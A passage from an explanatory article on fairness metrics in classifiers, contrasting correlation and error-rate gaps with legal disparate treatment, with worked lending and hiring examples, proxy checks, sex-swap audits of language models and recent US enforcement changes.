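With two labels, the root mean square combines the TPR gap and the TNR gap. If base rates are equal and φ is zero, the two gaps must have the same sign. The DFL model was therefore less accurate on one group's tweets, both positive and negative. This is a real example of the pattern in the invented loan classifier, which is less accurate for women.

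On the occupation task, even two summaries of the TPR gaps gave different results. BLIND left the root mean square gap for BERT essentially unchanged, at 0.137 compared with 0.136, but the gaps followed existing gender patterns less closely, as their correlation with the share of women in each occupation fell from 0.81 to 0.69.

In 2023, Jourdan and colleagues found a case where the selection-rate gap and the TPR gap agree with each other but not with the precision gap, which compares how often the label is correct for each sex. They replaced every first name in the biographies with "Camille" and used the same gender for all pronouns and titles. The new models labelled more women as surgeons and physicians. For both occupations, the selection-rate gap and the TPR gap moved in women's favour, while the precision gap moved in men's favour.

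The change narrowed the selection-rate and TPR gaps for surgeons, where the original models had favoured men, but widened them for physicians, where those models had already favoured women.

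## Can either measure show disparate treatment?

Neither φ nor the error-rate gaps can show disparate treatment on their own. They describe how decisions turned out for women and men, whereas disparate treatment depends on whether sex was a reason for those decisions. Both φ and the gaps can be large even if a bank's model never receives an applicant's sex, and φ can be zero even if the bank sets different cut-offs for women and men. A more direct test is to change only the stated sex on each application and check whether the decision changes.

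### Treatment and impact in US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main U.S. federal law against discrimination at work, bars employers from refusing to hire a person "because of" that person's sex. Since 1991, a claimant has only had to show that sex was "a motivating factor" in the decision, even if the employer had other reasons.

The U.S. Supreme Court defined disparate treatment and disparate impact in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977). In disparate treatment, an employer "simply treats some people less favorably than others" because of a protected attribute. The claimant has to prove a discriminatory motive, although a court can sometimes infer it from the difference in treatment. A disparate impact claim challenges a neutral practice that falls more harshly on one group, and it requires no proof of motive.

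To win a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the claimant can win by identifying an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. Business necessity is no defence against a claim of intentional discrimination. Selection rates and φ bear directly on whether there is a disparity, but are only indirect evidence of motive.

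Computer scientists use these terms differently from lawyers. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, note that technical papers commonly use "disparate impact" for unequal selection rates and "disparate treatment" for a classifier that isn't blind to the protected attribute. They prefer "impact disparity" and "treatment disparity" for the technical ideas, because a classifier can meet the technical criteria and still break the law. Confusingly, Zafar and colleagues call unequal error rates "disparate mistreatment". A classifier that violates equalized odds doesn't necessarily involve disparate treatment in the legal sense, since error rates can differ even when nobody has taken sex into account.

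### Federal enforcement in 2025 and 2026

US federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing rules against disparate impact. In an April 2025 executive order, President Donald Trump told all agencies to give such enforcement low priority. The White House argued in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) that disparate-impact liability forces employers to balance outcomes by race.

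The order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule for review, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. According to the National Law Review, final action is projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027.

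Lending falls under a different statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removes disparate impact, or the "effects test", from its regulation under that act. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already told Congress it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

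Two other agencies made similar changes in the summer of 2026. The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule for schools in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule, a key tool used to assess*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission had made its change by 11 August, when Appel published *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026). The commission argued that it has no authority to bring cases without evidence of intent (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

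Private claimants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and state and local agencies can enforce their own laws. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the Justice Department's opinion does not amend the statute or bind the courts. The briefing also covers a rebuttal by former EEOC leaders, who call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated decision systems for unjustified barriers.

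The federal position makes it more important to know what a disparity shows about intent. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the Justice Department's lawyers contrasting the EEOC's approach with one that imposes liability only when a disparity supports "a strong inference of intentional discrimination". An auditor who reports φ or the error-rate gaps to someone who takes that view has to explain why they support such an inference.

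### Two banks with the same eight counts

The confusion matrices alone can't show disparate treatment, because a single rule for everyone can produce exactly the same counts. One of the two banks below uses the rule from Long's example, approving every applicant with a high enough estimated chance of repaying, and sets the cut-off at 60% for everyone. The other bank uses 60% for men and 75% for women. Both banks' estimates are accurate.

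| Estimated chance of repaying | Men at either bank | Women at the bank with one cut-off | Women at the bank with two cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 500 | 800 | 0 |
| About 13% | 0 | 0 | 700 |

Each bank approves 500 men and 200 women, of whom 400 men and 160 women would repay. These are the same counts as in Long's example, so both banks have a TPR gap of −0.30, a TNR gap of +0.14 and a φ of −0.31. But the bank with two cut-offs refuses 100 women whom it would have approved if they had been men, while the other bank refuses no women because of their sex.

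Real models that have no access to sex can also have large gaps between women and men, as the income predictions in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* showed. Other features, such as occupation or working hours, can differ between women and men, and predictions based on those features can then differ too.

Disparate treatment can also leave φ at zero. In the original loan example, suppose the bank lowers the cut-off for women until it approves 140 more. It now approves 450 people of each sex, so φ is zero, but it lends to some women with scores at which it refuses men. If 40 of the extra 140 women would repay, the TPR gap rises from 0 to +0.13 and the TNR gap falls from 0 to −0.14, so the gaps would show a difference here that φ does not.

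Error-rate gaps of zero don't rule out disparate treatment. The method Hardt and colleagues propose for reaching equalized odds makes error rates equal by adjusting decisions separately for each group, so it treats people differently based on their group.

In hiring, using separate cut-offs for women and men to bring φ to zero may be illegal. Title VII prohibits employers from using "different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests on the basis of sex. The prohibition could apply to a classifier if a court regarded its score as the result of such a test.

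### Models trained with sex but run without it

Some developers try to equalise selection rates by using people's sex during training, for example to penalise a correlation between sex and the predictions, without giving it to the finished model. Lipton and colleagues call these methods disparate learning processes. One example is the covariance limit of Zafar and colleagues.

Lipton and colleagues tested that method on 2,000 simulated job applicants. In the simulated history, an employer had hired based only on work experience, which averaged about 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair on average, but hair length had played no part in hiring. An ordinary classifier trained on these data was 96% accurate and selected women at 26% of the rate for men.

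With the covariance limit, women's selection rate rose to 105% of men's, so φ was close to zero. Accuracy fell to 74%. The classifier had no access to sex, so it closed the gap by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with 12 or more years of experience because their hair was short, and accepted some less experienced men because theirs was long.

Lipton and colleagues found a similar problem using real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science, where men and women had almost equal admission rates. They simulated past discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's "admit" labels to "reject". An ordinary model trained on the altered records selected women at 71.4% of the men's rate, and the covariance limit raised this to 77.6%. But the limit also changed 43 decisions from "admit" to "reject", five of them for women whose other features resembled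 men's.

Separate cut-offs would have raised the ratio slightly further, to 78.3%, with the same accuracy, and could have brought it close to 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point in accuracy. Lipton and colleagues prove that this advantage is general, because for any given pair of selection rates, the most accurate rule selects the people with the highest estimated chances within each sex. Separate cut-offs also preserve the order of applicants within each sex, so a woman with short hair never loses her place to a less promising woman with longer hair.

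Their argument assumes accurate estimates of everyone's chances, and it concerns accuracy rather than legality. But it weakens the claim that leaving sex out of the finished model avoids treating people differently. If the other features reveal sex completely, the model can infer sex and apply any rule that depends on it. Lipton and colleagues consider such a model as legally suspect as one that receives sex directly.

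### Proxies and legitimate predictors

A proxy is a feature that stands in for sex in a decision. Most useful features correlate with sex to some extent, so correlation alone doesn't make a feature a proxy. A better check is whether the feature still predicts the true label among people of the same sex.

Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men in the loan example subscribe to a certain magazine, and subscribing is unrelated to repayment.

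| | Subscribers who would repay | Non-subscribers who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 240 of 800 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Men | 100 of 200 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Everyone | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) |

Among all applicants, subscribers are less likely to repay, so a model without access to sex would count the subscription against them. Among women alone or men alone, subscribers are as likely to repay as non-subscribers. The subscription is therefore purely a proxy for sex, as is hair length in the simulated hiring data. Income would probably pass the check, because people with higher incomes are likely to repay more often within each sex.

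An auditor can apply the same check to a complete model by training a test version that also has sex as an input. If the weight on a feature drops to zero, the feature was only a proxy for sex. The test version shouldn't be used for real decisions.

Many features both predict the outcome and act as proxies for sex. A career break, for example, may be informative about an applicant's finances, but applicants who have taken one are also more likely to be women. An auditor can remove such a feature and compare the loss of accuracy with the reduction in the disparity. This comparison is also relevant to a disparate-impact claim, because the claimant can propose an alternative practice.

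Biased labels can make a proxy for sex look legitimate. If managers gave unfairly low ratings to women with children, career breaks would predict those ratings even among women.

A combination of features can reveal sex even if no single feature does. An auditor can test for this by training a second model to predict sex from the classifier's inputs. In the admissions data, such a model ranked a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This weak link between the inputs and sex was still enough for the covariance limit to disadvantage five women.

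Statistics can't show why someone chose a feature, which matters for disparate treatment. Lipton and colleagues count intentional discrimination through proxies as disparate treatment, and give literacy tests for voters as an example. Title VII allows professionally developed ability tests unless an employer designs, intends or uses them to discriminate. Two employers could therefore use the same test and get the same φ, even though only one of them broke this rule.

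### Changing only the stated sex

Researchers have long tested for discrimination with correspondence experiments, in which they send out applications that differ only in details such as the applicant's name. An auditor can test a classifier similarly by submitting every file twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, and comparing the two decisions.

φ is much easier to interpret in this setting. Each file appears once under each sex, so the "women" and the "men" have the same qualifications and the same base rate. The part of the selection-rate gap that comes from base rates is therefore zero, and the gap estimates the average effect of stated sex on the decision.

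Suppose an employer's classifier accepts 300 of 1,000 files when they belong to men and 250 when they belong to women.

| | Accepted as female | Refused as female | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as male | 220 | 80 | 300 |
| Refused as male | 30 | 670 | 700 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The selection-rate gap is −0.05. Half of the 2,000 submissions are female and the overall selection rate is 0.275, so

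φ = −0.05 × √(0.25 / (0.275 × 0.725)) ≈ −0.056

This is a small correlation, but the classifier accepts 80 files only as male and 30 only as female, so stated sex changes the decision for 110 files, or 11% of the total. The gap reflects only the difference between 80 and 30, and φ depends only on that difference and the table's totals. With the same totals, the number of files affected could be anything from 50 to 550. If the classifier had accepted 55 files only as male and 55 only as female, φ would have been zero.

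The pairing also makes the evidence stronger than the usual threshold for φ suggests. Treating the submissions as 2,000 separate people gives a 95% interval for the gap of about −0.09 to −0.01. But the 890 files with matching decisions add no uncertainty about the direction of the effect, and an interval that takes the pairs into account runs from −0.07 to −0.03. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired decisions, compares the 80 with the 30 and gives

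(80 − 30)² / (80 + 30) ≈ 22.7

The ordinary chi-squared statistic is only about 6.3. Both statistics are above the 5% threshold of 3.84, but an auditor who ignored the pairs could miss an effect in a smaller audit.

Counting changed decisions can exaggerate the effect of sex if the classifier's answers vary from run to run, as those of language models often do. An auditor should therefore also submit some files twice with the same sex. If 60 of 1,000 decisions change when the files are identical, many of the 110 may be random too. But random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so they wouldn't explain why 80 went one way and 30 the other. φ is more reliable evidence of an average preference for one sex, while the number of changed decisions is more informative when repeated runs agree.

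The test distinguishes the two banks above. If an auditor resubmits the women's applications as men's, the bank with one cut-off changes no decisions, and the bank with two cut-offs approves another 100. The second bank rejected those 100 applications because of the applicants' sex, in the ordinary sense of "because of". In a legal case, the claimant may still have to prove the employer's motive, and an employer who bought the classifier may not have known how it worked.

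A classifier can also pass the test and discriminate by proxy. The one that favoured long hair would pass perfectly, because it doesn't receive the applicant's sex. Changing hair length as well would expose it, but then the auditor has to decide which features count as part of a person's sex and which are qualifications. Changing work experience to match the male average, for example, would bring back the difference in qualifications that the test was meant to remove.

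### A sex-swap audit of language models

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, tried this approach on real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They used the files of 801 applicants, 67% of them women, who had submitted a résumé and recorded a video interview. A language model rated each candidate from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire") based on the résumé and interview transcript.

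Before changing any names, Gaebler and colleagues compared the rates at which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 selected women and men, using the original files. When they counted only a rating of 5 as a positive decision, the model selected women more often, although the estimate was imprecise. When they counted ratings of 4 and above, or 3 and above, the rates were nearly equal. They concluded that these comparisons couldn't distinguish a biased model from a difference in qualifications between women and men. φ would also fail to distinguish the two.

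They then made eight versions of every file, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, by changing names, pronouns and other details. That gave 6,408 files for each of eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. To check that the changes worked, they asked the models to identify each invented candidate's sex and race. In most cases, the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time.

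The models generally rated the female versions moderately higher than the male versions. Gaebler and colleagues found that the difference was a small fraction of a standard deviation of the ratings. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average for women was 0.1 standard deviations higher, and the employer accepted about 27.5% of candidates, the selection-rate gap would be about +0.03 and φ about +0.04. Without pairing, an audit of 801 male and 801 female files would usually miss an effect that small, because φ would have to reach 0.049 to be detected.

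The pattern persisted with GPT-3.5 when Gaebler and colleagues reworded the instructions, told the model to follow anti-discrimination rules, gave it only the résumés, or replaced the Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. They still warn against generalising, because some other audits found similar disparities and others found opposite ones. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The result is therefore good evidence that stated sex can affect a language model's ratings, but weak evidence about the systems employers or lenders use now.

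The one comparison in *AgentFairBench* that failed the four-fifths rule was between white men's and Black women's names, so it can't show how much of the disparity comes from sex. Gaebler and colleagues avoid this problem by creating a version of each file for every combination of sex and race.

Current rules don't necessarily require this kind of test. Since July 2023, New York City has required independent audits of automated hiring tools, but the auditors have to publish only each group's selection rate relative to the highest group's. Gaebler and colleagues note that employers aren't legally required to act on a disparity, and they cite a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

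### φ and the gaps as circumstantial evidence

Often nobody can run a swap test, because the decisions are in the past or the organisation won't give access to its classifier. The only evidence may then be circumstantial. The best argument for using φ as such evidence comes from *Teamsters*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that a trucking company had routinely discriminated on purpose.

In March 1971 the company had 6,472 employees, of whom 314 were Black, and 1,828 long-distance drivers, of whom 8 were Black. It had hired all eight after the lawsuit began. About 2.5% of the Black employees had these better-paid jobs, compared with 30% of everyone else. With Black employees coded as 1, φ between race and having such a job is only −0.13, slightly closer to zero than in the loan example. But the lowest possible value with those totals is −0.14, which would occur if none of the long-distance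 drivers were Black.

The Court reasoned that, unless something else explains the difference, fair hiring should eventually produce a workforce that roughly resembles the local population. It called a severe imbalance "often a telltale sign of purposeful discrimination". The argument is strong because people who discriminate rarely admit it, and because φ reflects the effect of proxies as well as direct use of the protected attribute. φ also doesn't depend on labels that the people suspected of discrimination may have assigned.

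Besides the statistics, the government presented testimony about more than 40 specific incidents. One Black driver who asked to transfer said a manager had told him that the company wasn't "ready for this right now". The company blamed the imbalance on low staff turnover, but it had hired hundreds of long-distance drivers between July 1965 and January 1969, none of them Black. The Court warned that small samples weaken statistical evidence, and that the general population may differ from the people qualified for the job.

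An auditor who uses φ as evidence of intent needs to know its attainable range, the number of decisions, and who applied and who was qualified. If women's selection rate is lower than men's by more than the difference in base rates, qualifications alone can't explain the gap. The auditor also needs evidence of how the decisions were made, such as the classifier's inputs, the reasons for choosing them, or emails and testimony.

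The TPR and TNR gaps are most useful for answering the common defence that fewer women were qualified. If an employer rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, a shortage of qualified women doesn't explain the whole disparity. The signs of the gaps can also help, because a secretly higher cut-off for women would produce a negative TPR gap and a positive TNR gap.

A single cut-off can produce the same signs, as the two banks show. An auditor who suspects separate cut-offs should therefore obtain the scores and compare decisions about women and men with the same score. A consistent difference at the same score is much stronger evidence than either gap. If the scores themselves may include a penalty for women, the auditor also has to check how the model calculates them.

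Measuring the error-rate gaps also requires true labels that don't come from the managers under suspicion, such as later job performance or actual repayment, because biased records can hide a TPR gap.
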